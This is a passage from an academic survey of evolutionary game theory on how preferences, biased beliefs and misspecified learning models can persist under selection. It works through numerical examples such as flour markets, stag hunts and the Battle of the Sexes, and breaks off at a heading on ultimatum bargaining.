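Some preferences can help their owners even if nobody else knows about them. Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, start from the fact that people make mistakes when they work out which action pays best. A taste for one action makes them less likely to miss it when it pays best, but more likely to choose it when it doesn't. Such a taste can therefore raise earnings if one of these mistakes is more common or lowers earnings more than the other.

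Suppose a cloth merchant has to decide each day whether to be honest about a flaw. On eight days in ten, customers would discover a lie, and honesty earns 2 more than lying. On the other two days, lying earns 2 more. The merchant judges each day imperfectly, and is honest with probability

1/(1 + e^−(x + t)),

where *x* is the material advantage of honesty that day and *t* is the merchant's taste for it.

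| Taste for honesty | Honest when honesty pays | Honest when lying pays | Average gain over always lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 88% | 12% | 1.36 |
| t = 1 | 95% | 27% | 1.42 |

The merchant with a taste for honesty sometimes tells the truth at a loss, but earns more overall. If merchants never made mistakes, the taste could not raise their earnings. Since the benefit comes from the merchant's own choices, it doesn't depend on customers seeing the taste or on honest people meeting each other.

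Mohlin and Rigos predict that people will dislike lying more where others are more likely to detect lies. They extend the model to games in which each player gains more from an action when others take it too. In 2006, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a related argument about individual decisions. They suggested that evolution can't give people correct beliefs about every situation, but can adjust their preferences so that the resulting mistakes do less harm.

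This mechanism explains less than commitment does. It favours tastes for actions that are usually advantageous, so it could explain why honest people stay honest when a lie would go undetected, but it doesn't explain why a seller would overproduce when the rival doesn't respond.

Preferences can also be useful because people face unfamiliar games. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) generated thousands of random symmetric games with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 10. They compared people who cared about their own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, their lead over the other player, or regret, which is the difference between what a person earned and the most they could have earned given the other player's action.

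Some of these people had no idea what the other player would do, and chose the action with the best worst case. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, someone who applies this rule to payoffs hunts hare, which guarantees 1. Someone who applies it to regret hunts stag, because their regret is at most 1 if they hunt stag and at most 2 if they hunt hare. Two players who apply the rule to regret earn 3 each, while two who apply it to payoffs earn 1 each.

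Galeazzi and Franke prove that if everyone chooses by worst case, regret is the only one of the four preferences that is stable across all such games, although it does not do best in every individual game. In their simulations, regret minimisers averaged 6.63 against each other, while cautious payoff maximisers averaged 6.46 against them. The advantage disappears when people assign probabilities to the other player's actions, because minimising expected regret and maximising expected payoff then lead to the same choice.

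Galeazzi and Franke also let people who judged actions by their worst case compete with people who thought the other player's two actions were equally likely. With rare mutations, about two thirds of the population ended up caring about regret and 28 percent about their own payoffs. People who cared about the sum of payoffs or about their lead over the other player made up less than 6 percent in total.

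## What if people inherit biased beliefs instead of preferences?

An importer may bring too much flour because they love selling, or because they want only money but underestimate how much the miller will bring. The miller responds the same way in either case, so a mistaken belief can commit someone to an action just as an unusual preference can.

Heller and Winter build their theory of biased-belief equilibrium on this idea. Everyone wants the highest material payoff, but each person inherits a rule that distorts what they think the opponent is doing. If the opponent plays *s*, someone with the rule *ψ* believes that the opponent plays *ψ*(*s*). An unbiased person has the rule *ψ*(*s*) = *s*. A pair of rules and a pair of actions *s₁* and *s₂* form an equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

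- *s₁* is a best reply to *ψ₁*(*s₂*), and *s₂* is a best reply to *ψ₂*(*s₁*).
- Neither player would earn a higher material payoff with a different rule, given the other player's rule.

Suppose the importer always believes that the miller brings nothing. The importer then brings 6 units, the best reply to nothing. An unbiased miller responds with 3, the price is 3, and the importer earns 18 and the miller 9. No other belief would earn the importer more, because 18 is the most the importer can earn against a miller who always plays a best reply. The miller cannot gain from a bias either, because the importer will bring 6 units anyway and the best reply to that is 3. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of this kind, with one stubborn player and one flexible one.

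An importer with a taste for selling of 3 also brought 6 units while the miller brought 3, but that outcome did not last. Millers could gain by acquiring a taste of their own, because that importer would see it and cut back, but an importer who always expects the miller to bring nothing never cuts back. A stubborn miller facing a flexible importer is just as stable an outcome, so the theory does not predict which side will be stubborn.

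The stubborn player's advantage shrinks if others often fail to notice unusual types. In Heller and Winter's online appendix, the opponent notices an unusual type with probability *p*, and the importer's stable output becomes 12/(3 − *p*). When *p* is one half, the importer brings 4.8 units, believing that the miller brings 2.4, and earns 17.28. As *p* falls towards zero, the importer's output falls towards the usual 4 units.

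### What happens to someone with a different belief?

When one player's rule changes, the new pair of rules may have several equilibria. Heller and Winter define three versions of their concept, which differ in how many of these equilibria must leave the deviator no better off.

Suppose a carter and a boatman receive a joint tip, and each either shares or grabs. If both share, they get 4 each. If only one grabs, that person gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both grab, they get nothing. Everyone believes that other people grab half the time, no matter how often they actually do. Sharing and grabbing then both seem worth 3, so people are willing to share, and they earn 4 each.

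Now a carter appears who believes that boatmen always share, and who therefore always grabs. The boatmen are still indifferent between sharing and grabbing, so both responses are equilibria. This carter gets 6 if they share and nothing if they grab.

- The weak version requires only that the deviator gain nothing in at least one equilibrium. Sharing passes, because the boatmen might grab from this carter.
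- The standard version requires that the deviator gain nothing in at least one plausible equilibrium. An equilibrium is implausible if the opponent treats the deviator differently without perceiving any difference in behaviour, when the usual treatment would also be an equilibrium. Sharing fails, because boatmen think this carter grabs half the time, like any other carter, and so have no reason to stop sharing.
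- The strong version requires that the deviator gain nothing in any equilibrium.

The standard and strong versions also require beliefs to be monotone. When the opponent does more of something, a person with a monotone belief may misjudge the size of the increase but never thinks the opponent is doing less of it.

The standard and strong versions give different results for the coin-tossing equilibrium of the stag hunt when everyone believes that the other side tosses a coin, whatever it actually does. An archer who always hunts stag earns 1 if the beaters keep tossing coins, but 2 if they always hunt stag with this archer. The standard version excludes the second case because the beaters have no reason to change, but the strong version includes it, so these beliefs satisfy only the standard version.

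### Why the strong version is a test of stability

Heller and Winter prove that the strong version is equivalent to stability against mutants who enter one population at a time. Suppose everyone in population 1 has rule *ψ₁* and plays *s₁*, and everyone in population 2 has rule *ψ₂* and plays *s₂*. A few mutants with another rule, *ψ′*, then enter population 1.

The mutants meet only the incumbents of population 2. Together they settle on actions *s₁′* and *s₂′*, where *s₁′* is a best reply to *ψ′*(*s₂′*) and *s₂′* is a best reply to *ψ₂*(*s₁′*). These pairs of actions are exactly the equilibria that could follow if a single player switched from *ψ₁* to *ψ′*. The incumbents of population 1 never meet the mutants, so they still earn *π₁*(*s₁*, *s₂*). Stability and the strong version therefore both require

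π₁(s₁′, s₂′) ≤ π₁(s₁, s₂)

for every rule *ψ′* and every such pair of actions, and they require the same of population 2. The standard version corresponds in the same way to a weaker kind of stability, in which mutants need only fail to gain in one plausible equilibrium.

Heller and Winter only sketch the stricter condition, described earlier, for mutants who enter both populations at once. This condition also compares how mutants and incumbents do against the other population's mutants.

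Beliefs that pass the strong version can fail this condition. For example, if all beaters and archers believe the other side always hunts hare, unbiased mutants who enter both populations can upset the outcome with a secret handshake, as materialists did when everyone loved hunting hare.

### Which biases does selection favour?

Every Nash equilibrium can persist if everyone expects others to play their usual part, and keeps expecting this whatever those others do. In the flour market, each seller correctly believes that the other will bring 4 units, and so brings 4. A mutant cannot change what the other side does, so it can do no better than to bring 4 itself.

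Unbiased beliefs would not protect this outcome, because an importer who expected the miller to bring nothing would earn 18 instead of 16. Heller and Winter describe the unbiased miller as someone who keeps looking for signs that an opponent is different, which makes the miller exploitable. A miller with a rigid belief ignores such signs and, in this market, behaves just like someone who has inherited a fixed output of 4.

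Biased beliefs add no new outcomes when one player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the opponent does. In the dilemma of careful and careless work, a weaver who wants only money does careless work whatever they believe about the dyer. A weaver with unusual preferences might do careful work, so beliefs can explain less here than preferences.

Heller and Winter get around this by adding a third action, withdrawal, which leaves both players with nothing. Their players mistake cooperation for withdrawal, so they think nothing they do will matter and are willing to cooperate. They still recognise defection and respond to it. This belief is not monotone, and it is hard to see why anyone would make that mistake.

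In games with continuous actions, the stable biases depend on how each side responds to the other. Wishful thinking means believing that your opponent is choosing an action that is better for you than the one they actually choose. It is stable both when actions are complements and when they are substitutes.

In the glassblower and engraver's workshop, efforts are complements. A glassblower who thinks the engraver is putting in an effort of 30 puts in 24, as the altruistic glassblower did, and gains for the same reason.

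Pessimism would not last in this workshop. A glassblower who underestimated the engraver's effort would work too little. With an accurate belief, the glassblower would work more and be better off even if the engraver's effort didn't change. An engraver with monotone beliefs would notice the direction of the change and work at least as hard as before, so the glassblower would gain.

Heller and Winter apply the same reasoning to two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers live all along it, and walking its full length costs a customer 1. Unbiased shopkeepers charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. Suppose instead that each shopkeeper thinks the other is charging 3 when the real price is 2, and 2 when it is 1.50. Given these beliefs, each shopkeeper's best reply is to match the other's real price. They can then both charge 2 and earn 1 each, because if one cuts its price, the other matches the cut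 and the first gains no customers.

With substitutes, wishful thinking means underestimating the rival's output. An importer who underestimates the miller brings more flour, and the miller brings less. If each seller believes the other brings half as much as they really do, both can bring 4.8 units and earn 11.52 each, the same outcome as with a taste for selling. Wishful thinking makes the two shopkeepers richer and the two flour sellers poorer. But the more wishful of the two shopkeepers earns less than the other, while the more wishful of the two flour sellers earns more.

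Pessimism is stable in mixed cases, where one player's best reply rises with the opponent's action and the other's falls. Heller and Winter give the examples of markets in which one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, and contests between a favourite and an underdog.

The Battle of the Sexes is also a mixed case. A male gains if females are fast, and they are fast when they expect males to be faithful. He therefore benefits from a mistaken belief that keeps him faithful, such as that females are coyer than they are. A female gains if males are faithful, and they are faithful when females are coy. She therefore benefits from believing that males philander more than they do, which keeps her coy.

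For example, suppose males believe females are coy nine times in ten, whatever females do, and females believe males are faithful only five eighths as often as they really are. Males are then always faithful. Females think males are faithful five times in eight, so being coy and being fast seem equally good to them, and they are fast. Everyone earns 5. If a male philanders even occasionally, females think he is faithful less than five times in eight, so they are coy with him and he earns at most 2. These beliefs pass the strong version, but they depend on females being exactly indifferent, much as Tu and Juang's preferences for the same outcome depended on indifferent males.

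### How much does the theory predict?

In the flour market, an outcome can be a biased-belief equilibrium if each seller brings at most 6 units, brings at least the best reply to the other's output, and earns more than 9. If both bring the same amount, that amount can be anything from 4 units to about 5.1, so the theory of biased beliefs predicts the direction of the mistake but not its size. Selection on a taste for selling led to a single amount, 4.8 units.

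The beliefs that support these outcomes can be peculiar. Suppose both sellers bring 4.8 units, and an unbiased importer enters who would prefer to bring 3.6. To stop this importer from gaining, millers have to respond with at least 5.2 units, so they must exaggerate the cut and think the importer is bringing no more than 1.6. In Heller and Winter's proof, the millers also ignore anything the importer brings beyond 4.8 units, although the outcome would still hold if they cut back slightly in response.

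If beliefs need not be monotone, far more outcomes are possible. Suppose each seller believes that a rival who brings *x* units is bringing 12 − 2*x*. The best reply to that belief is *x*, so each seller matches the other, and they can sustain the flour cartel of 3 units each. But the cartel then depends on an absurd belief, because the miller thinks the importer is bringing less flour when the importer is actually bringing more.

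Monotone beliefs rule this out. An importer who brought slightly more than 3 units would gain if the miller still brought 3, and a miller who saw that the importer's quantity had risen would not bring more than 3.

Heller and Winter prove that in large classes of games, almost any outcome can be stable if beliefs need not be monotone or if implausible equilibria count. The outcome has to meet two conditions. Each player's action must be a best reply to something the opponent might do, and each player must earn more than the opponent could hold them to using only actions that are best replies in this sense. The tip was an example of the case where implausible equilibria count, because people could punish a deviator who looked no different to them, and the threat of this punishment could support almost any outcome.

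The theory's predictions therefore come mostly from its restrictions on beliefs and responses rather than from selection alone. It seems reasonable to require that people get the direction of a change right. The restriction on implausible equilibria is also sensible, but it depends on how people settle into a new equilibrium, which the theory does not model.

### Learning with a wrong model of the world

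An importer who thinks the miller brings no flour could correct the mistake by looking around the market. A bias is more plausible if what people see never contradicts it. Several economists have therefore studied people who learn from data but have the wrong model of how the data arise. These people inherit a set of possible explanations and adopt the one that best fits their experience.

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* gives an example from a market with two sellers. In the flour market, suppose an importer is sure that each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, and uses past prices to estimate how strong demand is. If the importer brings 6 units and the miller 3, the price is 3. The importer infers from this that the price would be 7.50 if nobody brought any flour, when it would really be 12. Given that estimate, 6 units is the importer's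 best reply. The importer earns 18 and keeps seeing prices that fit the wrong model.

If the importer had also considered the true effect of output possible, they could have learned it from the data and lost their advantage. People with a wrong model can do better than unbiased people only if the model excludes the truth. The advantage also depends on millers being able to recognise the importer's type. If types are hidden, unbiased people never do worse than others, as with hidden preferences.

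Learning can turn a harmful bias into a useful one. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) gives an example in which two firms each receive private information about demand, and some firms exaggerate how similar the other firm's information is to their own. After good news, a biased firm expects its rival to produce a lot, so it produces less itself, which lowers its profit if its rival is unbiased. But if the firm also has to learn how strongly output affects prices, it sees that prices are higher than it expected. It concludes that output has little effect on prices and produces more. This effect outweighs the first, so the bias raises the firm's profit.

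Learning also lets people commit to different actions in different situations. He and Libgober consider people who face several games without being told which one they are in. Someone with a fixed belief can adapt only if the opponent's behaviour differs between the games, while a learner can also adapt to the results.

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* shows this with two equally likely games, each with three actions. An unbiased opponent may choose action 3 in either game, and someone with a fixed belief has to respond to it the same way in both. The table lists the chance of success against unbiased opponents. For fixed beliefs, this is the highest chance the person can guarantee.

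| Type | First game | Second game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Learner with a wrong model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The learner in the last row believes that success depends only on their own action, a mistake called the illusion of control. This person learns from experience which action does best in the current game once the opponent has responded to it, which is the action they would choose if they could move first. Learners of this kind can invade an unbiased population whenever moving first would be an advantage in at least one game and the results reveal which game people are playing. In the example, no fixed belief guarantees that the people who hold it can invade.

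### When a bias pays only if it is common

If a fixed type does worse than another type against every kind of opponent, it does worse no matter how common it becomes. This need not hold for learners, because their beliefs depend on whom they meet. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* shows this with an investment game. In a version with convenient numbers, two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns an amount equal to the partners' total investment, and the second unit costs 5.50.

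| | Invest 1 | Invest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest 1** | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Invest 2** | 0.5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Unbiased people always invest 1. A second type wrongly believes that a fixed loss of 6 reduces the return on each unit. These people see better returns than such a loss would allow, so they conclude that investment is more productive than it is.

When biased people are rare, they mostly meet unbiased partners. They invest 2 units and see a return of 3 on a total investment of 3, so they estimate that each unit invested adds 3 to the return instead of 1. The second unit therefore seems worthwhile to them even with a partner who invests 1. They earn 0.50, while unbiased people earn 2 with each other.

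When biased people are common, they mostly meet each other. Both invest 2 and see a return of 4 on a total of 4, which lowers their estimate to 2.5. They then think investing 2 is worthwhile only if their partner does too. They earn 2.50 with each other, but they invest 1 with unbiased people, who therefore earn 2. Either type can thus keep the other out once it is common.

This example has a single population. With two populations, the wrong model would have to become common in both, because people learn only from meeting members of the other population. If it entered just one, the people who held it would meet only unbiased partners and would never reach the belief that raises their payoffs.

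Unbiased people and learners can also coexist. Suppose two partners take turns deciding whether to end a venture, for up to six turns. Each time one of them continues, their joint earnings rise by 2, but if the other ends it on the next turn, the one who continued is 3 worse off than if they had ended it themselves. Two unbiased partners end the venture at once and earn nothing. Learners assume that a partner is equally likely to end it on every turn, and estimate that probability from experience. They continue until the last turn. If chance decides who goes first, the average earnings are as follows.

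| | Against unbiased | Against learners |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | 0 | 6.5 |
| **Learner** | 2.5 | 5 |

Learners and unbiased people each do better when most people are of the other type. The two types earn the same when learners make up 62.5 percent of the population. But in a version where people get nothing if their partner ends the venture, unbiased people always earn more, and the learners disappear.

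### Errors that survive because the corrections are worse

In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020) study people whose payoffs do not depend on anyone else's actions. A wrong belief then cannot influence an opponent, so people who hold one never earn more than people with correct beliefs. A wrong belief can still persist if the alternatives people come up with are even worse.

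In this model, each generation learns from the results of the one before, and ways of interpreting those results spread when they lead to better choices. Newcomers may adopt a successful person's way of interpreting data, but they draw their own conclusions from the data. Mutants consider every explanation that other people do, plus some new ones.

In one example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5. Tax rates rise with income, but the workers think that everyone pays the same rate. They underestimate the tax on extra income and choose 5, which leaves them about 2.60 on average after tax and the cost of effort. The best choice is 4, which would leave them about 2.80. Mutants realise that the rate may rise with income. But the workers' incomes lie close to the point where the higher rate begins, so the mutants see the rate rising steeply there and assume that it does so everywhere. They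 cut their effort to 3, which leaves them about 2.50. The mutants explain the data better but end up with less, so the belief in a single tax rate persists.

The biased belief would not survive if a mutation introduced belief in the true tax schedule, because those mutants would choose 4. So this explanation of bias works only if people don't happen to discover the truth, whereas a wrong model that influences opponents can succeed even when everyone else knows the truth.

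Learning also lets mutants change behaviour without earning more than anyone else. Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that when mutants try a different action, others can see the results. Those who still hold the old model may then realise that the action would give them a higher payoff, and adopt it. The old behaviour then disappears even if the mutants die out.

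## Does imitation actually lead to the stable states?

A stable configuration keeps rare mutants out, but a population may never reach it. In the town with two wharves, both are stable outcomes, so stability alone cannot predict which one a new town would use. Heifetz and colleagues raise this objection to much of the literature, arguing that a population's resistance to mutants is little evidence that selection could have produced that population.

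To answer this, we have to follow the shares of types over time. The replicator equation does this if we know what every type earns, but often we don't. A materialist boatman earns 3, 6 or 2 with a materialist carter, depending on whether they settle on the upper wharf, the lower wharf or the mixed equilibrium. Until we know which, we can't tell whether materialist boatmen are spreading. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, calls this problem the key obstacle to a general dynamic analysis. Tu and Juang avoid it by fixing how incumbents treat each other and checking every equilibrium that could arise when mutants enter.

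The same difficulty arises in models of other subjects. In *Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies* (2026), strategies change quickly and opinions slowly. The fast process has infinitely many resting states, so one has to trace strategies from their starting point to determine how opinions move.

### Types with only one equilibrium

Heifetz and colleagues avoid the obstacle by assuming that every pair of allowed types has exactly one equilibrium, so each pair earns a definite amount. They also assume that selection can eliminate inferior types step by step until one remains.

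The flour market meets both conditions. Suppose sellers' biases start anywhere between 0 and 6. An importer's best bias against a miller with bias *s* is 3 − *s*/4, which always lies between 1.5 and 3. An importer with a bias of 4 therefore always earns less than one with a bias of 3, and an importer with a bias of 1 always earns less than one with a bias of 1.5. These extreme types die out among importers, and among millers for the same reason. Once all remaining biases lie between 1.5 and 3, the best bias lies between 2.25 and about 2.63, and further rounds of elimination narrow the range towards 2.4.

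Selection therefore reaches 2.4 from any starting mix that includes every bias, as long as types with higher payoffs grow faster. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for a single population, but the argument also works for two, because a type that gets a lower payoff than another against every opponent becomes rarer relative to it, whatever the mix of types in the other population.

The theorem's weakness is that its first assumption excludes the types that make the biased outcome unstable. Matchers, for example, are excluded because two of them have many equilibria, but they are the mutants who upset this outcome by forming a cartel. The theorem can therefore show convergence to an outcome that is unstable under Tu and Juang's definition.

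### Letting noise choose the equilibrium

Norman allows several equilibria. People in a single population play a game with two actions, and each has a bias, an extra liking for one of the actions. Each player sees both players' biases with a slight error.

In the stag hunt, someone whose bias towards stag exceeds 1 hunts stag whatever the other hunter does. Someone who sees a partner close to that point can't rule out that the partner is past it, which makes stag more attractive. The same reasoning then applies to pairs with slightly weaker biases, and so on. As a result, a pair hunts stag if their biases add up to more than zero and hare if they add up to less, unless both have biases so strong that they ignore each other. Game theorists call the equilibrium selected this way risk-dominant.

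Every pair now earns a definite amount, so Norman can apply the replicator equation. Nearby populations move toward those whose biases lead them to hunt stag. Populations that hunt hare are unstable. If everyone has a bias of −2, for example, entrants with a bias of 0.5 hunt hare with the incumbents but stag with each other, so they spread.

Cooperation can also last in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though in a weaker sense, if cooperating lowers a player's payoff less when the partner cooperates than when the partner defects. Careful work lowers a weaver's payoff by 1 either way, so the weavers' dilemma is exactly on the boundary of this condition.

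These results depend on how people choose between equilibria. Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, assumes only that some rule picks one equilibrium for each pair. Efficient strict equilibria are still stable, but whether a stable outcome must be efficient depends on the rule.

With two populations, even a definite rule for choosing between equilibria may not determine the outcome. In the town with two wharves, two materialists use the lower wharf under risk dominance, because the product of their losses from deviating alone is larger there (2 × 6 against 3 × 3). If the carter has a visible bias *b* towards the upper wharf and the boatman a bias *c* towards the lower, they use the upper wharf when 9*b* − 5*c* exceeds 3. A carter with a bias of 1 therefore draws materialist boatmen to the upper wharf, and a boatman with a bias of 1.5 draws that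 carter back. Both biases keep growing until one side insists on its favourite wharf regardless, and the wharf the town ends up using depends on which side reaches that point first.

### Slow preferences and sudden changes

*Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 2000) models both processes at once. People in a single population have biases towards one of two actions and can't see each other's biases. They respond instantly to what the whole population is doing, while the mix of biases changes slowly.

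Suppose hunters meet at random. Ten percent always hunt stag, another 30 percent hunt stag as long as at least 35 percent of all hunters do, and the rest always hunt hare. At first, 40 percent hunt stag. They earn 0.8 on average and hare hunters earn 1, so newcomers copy hare hunters more often. If a tenth of hunters leave every year, the share hunting stag falls below 35 percent in the ninth year. The conditional stag hunters then all switch to hare, and the share hunting stag drops from about 35 percent to about 9 percent, although preferences have hardly changed since the year before.

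Sandholm derives when such jumps happen. Let *r* be the rate at which the share taking an action would change if people inherited actions directly. The actual rate is

r/(1 − Λφ),

where *Λ* measures how much more attractive the action becomes as more people take it, and *φ* is the density of people who are on the point of switching. In the stag hunt *Λ* is 2, so the change becomes infinitely fast when *φ* reaches one half. If behaviour can change only at some maximum speed, the jump becomes a rapid but gradual shift. Where the population ends up depends on whether more or less than half of the hunters hunt stag at the start.

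In games like chicken, an action becomes less attractive as it spreads, so *Λ* is negative. Behaviour then changes smoothly, more slowly than if people inherited actions, and always approaches the game's mixed equilibrium.

Sandholm's model also casts doubt on the coin-tossing equilibrium of the stag hunt, which Tu and Juang count as stable when preferences are hidden. If biases vary widely, a population in which half hunt stag can recover from a small deviation in behaviour. But if preferences shift so that slightly more than half hunt stag, stag hunters earn more, their preferences spread, and the population does not return to the equilibrium.

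Nobody gains from commitment in this model because nobody can see a bias. *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) also covers visible preferences, again assuming that people learn before preferences change. Stable outcomes must again be efficient if preferences are visible and Nash equilibria if they are hidden. We still can't tell from these conditions which of the outcomes that can last a population will reach.

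### Cycles between two populations

Two populations can also chase each other without settling anywhere. Suppose that in Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, males inherit being faithful or philandering, and females inherit being coy or fast. If *x* is the share of faithful males and *y* the share of coy females, the standard replicator equations are

x′ = x(1 − x)(12y − 10),

y′ = y(1 − y)(5 − 8x).

Nothing changes if *x*, the share of faithful males, is 5/8 and *y*, the share of coy females, is 5/6. But if more than 5/6 of females are coy, faithful males spread. Once more than 5/8 of males are faithful, fast females spread. Their spread favours philanderers, and more philanderers favour coy females again. The quantity *x*⁵(1 − *x*)³*y*¹⁰(1 − *y*)² stays constant, so the populations return exactly to where they started and repeat the cycle.

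Under the standard equations, a state in which both populations mix inherited strategies never attracts nearby states. In a single population playing chicken, drivers who hold course earn less as they become more common, which pushes their share back down. With two populations, such as males and females, a male's payoff depends only on what females do, so a strategy that spreads among males does not directly lower its own payoff.

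The averages over a full cycle are still 5/8 and 5/6. *Preference graphs* (2025) reports the same pattern for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also points out that the replicator equation describes a common method of learning. Materialists could stop the cycle by adjusting their behaviour, but if they learned by that method, their behaviour would cycle too.

The mentor rule changes this because it divides each equation by that population's average payoff. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses the same division in a model of farmers, where new farms go to existing farmers in proportion to what they invest in expansion. In that model a single mix of types covers every crop, so the division affects only the speed of change. In Dawkins's game, males and females have different average payoffs, so the division also affects the path.

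When the share of faithful males is above 5/8 and still rising, the extra faithful males raise the average male payoff, which slows the copying. When the share is falling back towards 5/8, they lower the average, which speeds up the copying. The same holds for females. Each population therefore moves away from its resting share more slowly than it returns, and the cycle spirals inwards. In Dawkins's game this happens for any outside income that keeps all payoffs positive.

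But the effect is very weak. With an outside income of 10 and a tenth of each population leaving every year, a small cycle takes about 420 years. If the share of faithful males swings by 20 percentage points on either side of 5/8, the swing takes well over 10,000 years to halve. If each year's newcomers all arrive together, small cycles grow instead, because newcomers respond to earnings that are out of date.

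Chance can also turn an inward spiral into an outward one. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) studies a simplified version of the game in which every payoff is 1 or −1. When people copy in proportion to fitness, large populations spiral inwards, but populations below a critical size spiral outwards until a type disappears. When people instead compare payoffs with one random member of their own population, as under proportional imitation, populations of any finite size spiral outwards. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (Claussen, 2007) simulates copying in proportion to fitness. With 50 males and 50 females, a type disappeared after a few generations, while populations of 10,000 moved towards the resting point.

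### Which population gives way

The relative speed at which two populations change can also decide which of two stable outcomes they reach. Suppose 70 percent of carters insist on the upper wharf and 70 percent of boatmen on the lower, and the rest of each population insists on the other wharf. Carters who insist on the upper wharf then earn 0.9 on average, and those who insist on the lower earn 1.4. Boatmen who insist on the upper wharf earn 2.1, and those who insist on the lower earn 1.8. Each population therefore moves towards the wharf that most of the other insists on, carters towards the lower and boatmen towards the upper.

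Under the mentor rule with equal turnover, carters change faster and the town ends up at the lower wharf. If boatmen turned over twenty times as fast as carters, they would give way first and the town would use the upper wharf. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) mentions a similar effect in partnerships between species, where the slower-evolving species can gain the advantage.

### Why secret handshakes take so long

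Secret-handshake mutants gain only when they meet each other, so they have almost no advantage while they are rare. Suppose they make up a share *e* of both populations, and a population consisting only of mutants would grow at a rate *g* relative to incumbents. Mutants meet each other in a share *e* of their encounters, so *e* grows at about *g·e*². The time they need to go from 1 to 10 percent is

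(1/0.01 − 1/0.10)/g = 90/g.

A mutant with a constant advantage *g* needs only about 2.3/*g*.

In the flour market, two matchers who meet earn 18 each, 56 percent more than the 11.52 that biased sellers earn. If a tenth of sellers leave every year, *g* is about 0.056. Matchers then take about 1,600 years to grow from 1 to 10 percent, while a type that earned 56 percent more from everyone would take about 40 years. If matchers are rarer in one population, they also spread more slowly in the other.

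While their advantage is this small, luck matters more than selection. With 1,000 importers and 1,000 millers, selection starts to outweigh luck only at roughly 40 matchers on each side. A single seller whose type has no advantage has a 1 in 40 chance of starting a group that large, and matchers need such groups in both populations at the same time. An inefficient outcome that is unstable in theory could therefore persist for as long as the market exists.

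### Drift among types that earn the same

Luck also changes the mix of types in a stable configuration. When males are faithful and females fast, incumbent females keep philandering from spreading by being coy with philanderers. A female who is fast with everyone also earns 5, so selection doesn't remove her type. But if luck raises this type's share above a third of females, a male who always philanders earns more than 5 on average, and philandering spreads.

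This is less likely in a larger population. If there are 300 females, a single female of the new type has a one in 100 chance of starting a group that reaches a third of the population. If there are 30,000, the chance is one in 10,000. If such females kept appearing, a small community would therefore lose this outcome fairly soon, while a large one could keep it for much longer.

Something similar may explain the simulations in *Cooperation and Competition*, where people learn strategies while preferences evolve. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with visible preferences, people with reciprocal preferences brought about cooperation, but only temporarily. While everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as reciprocators, and if they become common, selfish people can exploit them. An earlier version of the paper, *Cooperative prisoners and aggressive chickens*, had reported that people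 often cooperated.

### When copying is as fast as learning

Commitment raises an importer's earnings only after the millers have responded to it. An importer whose taste for selling is 3 earns 13.75 from millers who still bring 4 units and 18 from millers who have cut back to 3, while a materialist earns 16. Ignoring the intermediate stages, this taste spreads only if less than about 47 percent of the importer's encounters took place before the millers adapted. If newcomers choose mentors while the share is still higher, they copy materialists. Fast copying would have had a similar effect in the input game, by spreading the accurate beliefs that destroyed cooperation.

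*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* studies the effect of speed by letting learning rules compete. Two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as careful and careless work. Each occasionally considers a slight change of strategy and adopts it if it serves their goal. Selfish learners try to raise their own payoff, while fair team learners try to raise the total when the two payoffs are close and to narrow the gap when they are not.

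Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 percent of the simulations, but most pairs with at least one fair team learner cooperated. A fair team learner who starts out defecting occasionally tries cooperating and tends to arrive at a strategy that rewards the other player for cooperating, so a selfish partner learns to cooperate too. Fair team learners need to care about both the total payoff and equality. Learners who cared only about the total ended up cooperating with partners who exploited them, and those who cared only about equality often settled for equally low payoffs.

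In the simulations, successful learning rules then spread through a population according to the replicator equation. The result depended on how many times players could revise their strategies before others judged their success.

| Chances to revise | Which learning rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever is already common enough |
| More than about 60 | Fair team learning |

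With enough time to learn, fair team learners could take over from a starting share of one in a thousand. They spread much faster than secret-handshake mutants because they also do better with selfish partners, whom they meet all the time. Selfish learning could still prevail in some games where players do best by taking turns, because selfish learners already reach the highest average payoff there, even if they share it unequally.

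People may also stop learning too early. A materialist who wrongly believes that borrowers never repay will not lend, and so never discovers the mistake. An altruist who lends anyway may find that lending is profitable. Gamba (2011) shows that unselfish preferences can succeed this way even if nobody can see them. This can happen when people settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which their beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never try.

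## What has the approach explained, and does the evidence fit?

One early use of the approach was to explain why people turn down money in ultimatum bargaining. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites a compilation of three experimental studies in which 43 percent of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the money. If people cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

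### Who turns down a low offer?

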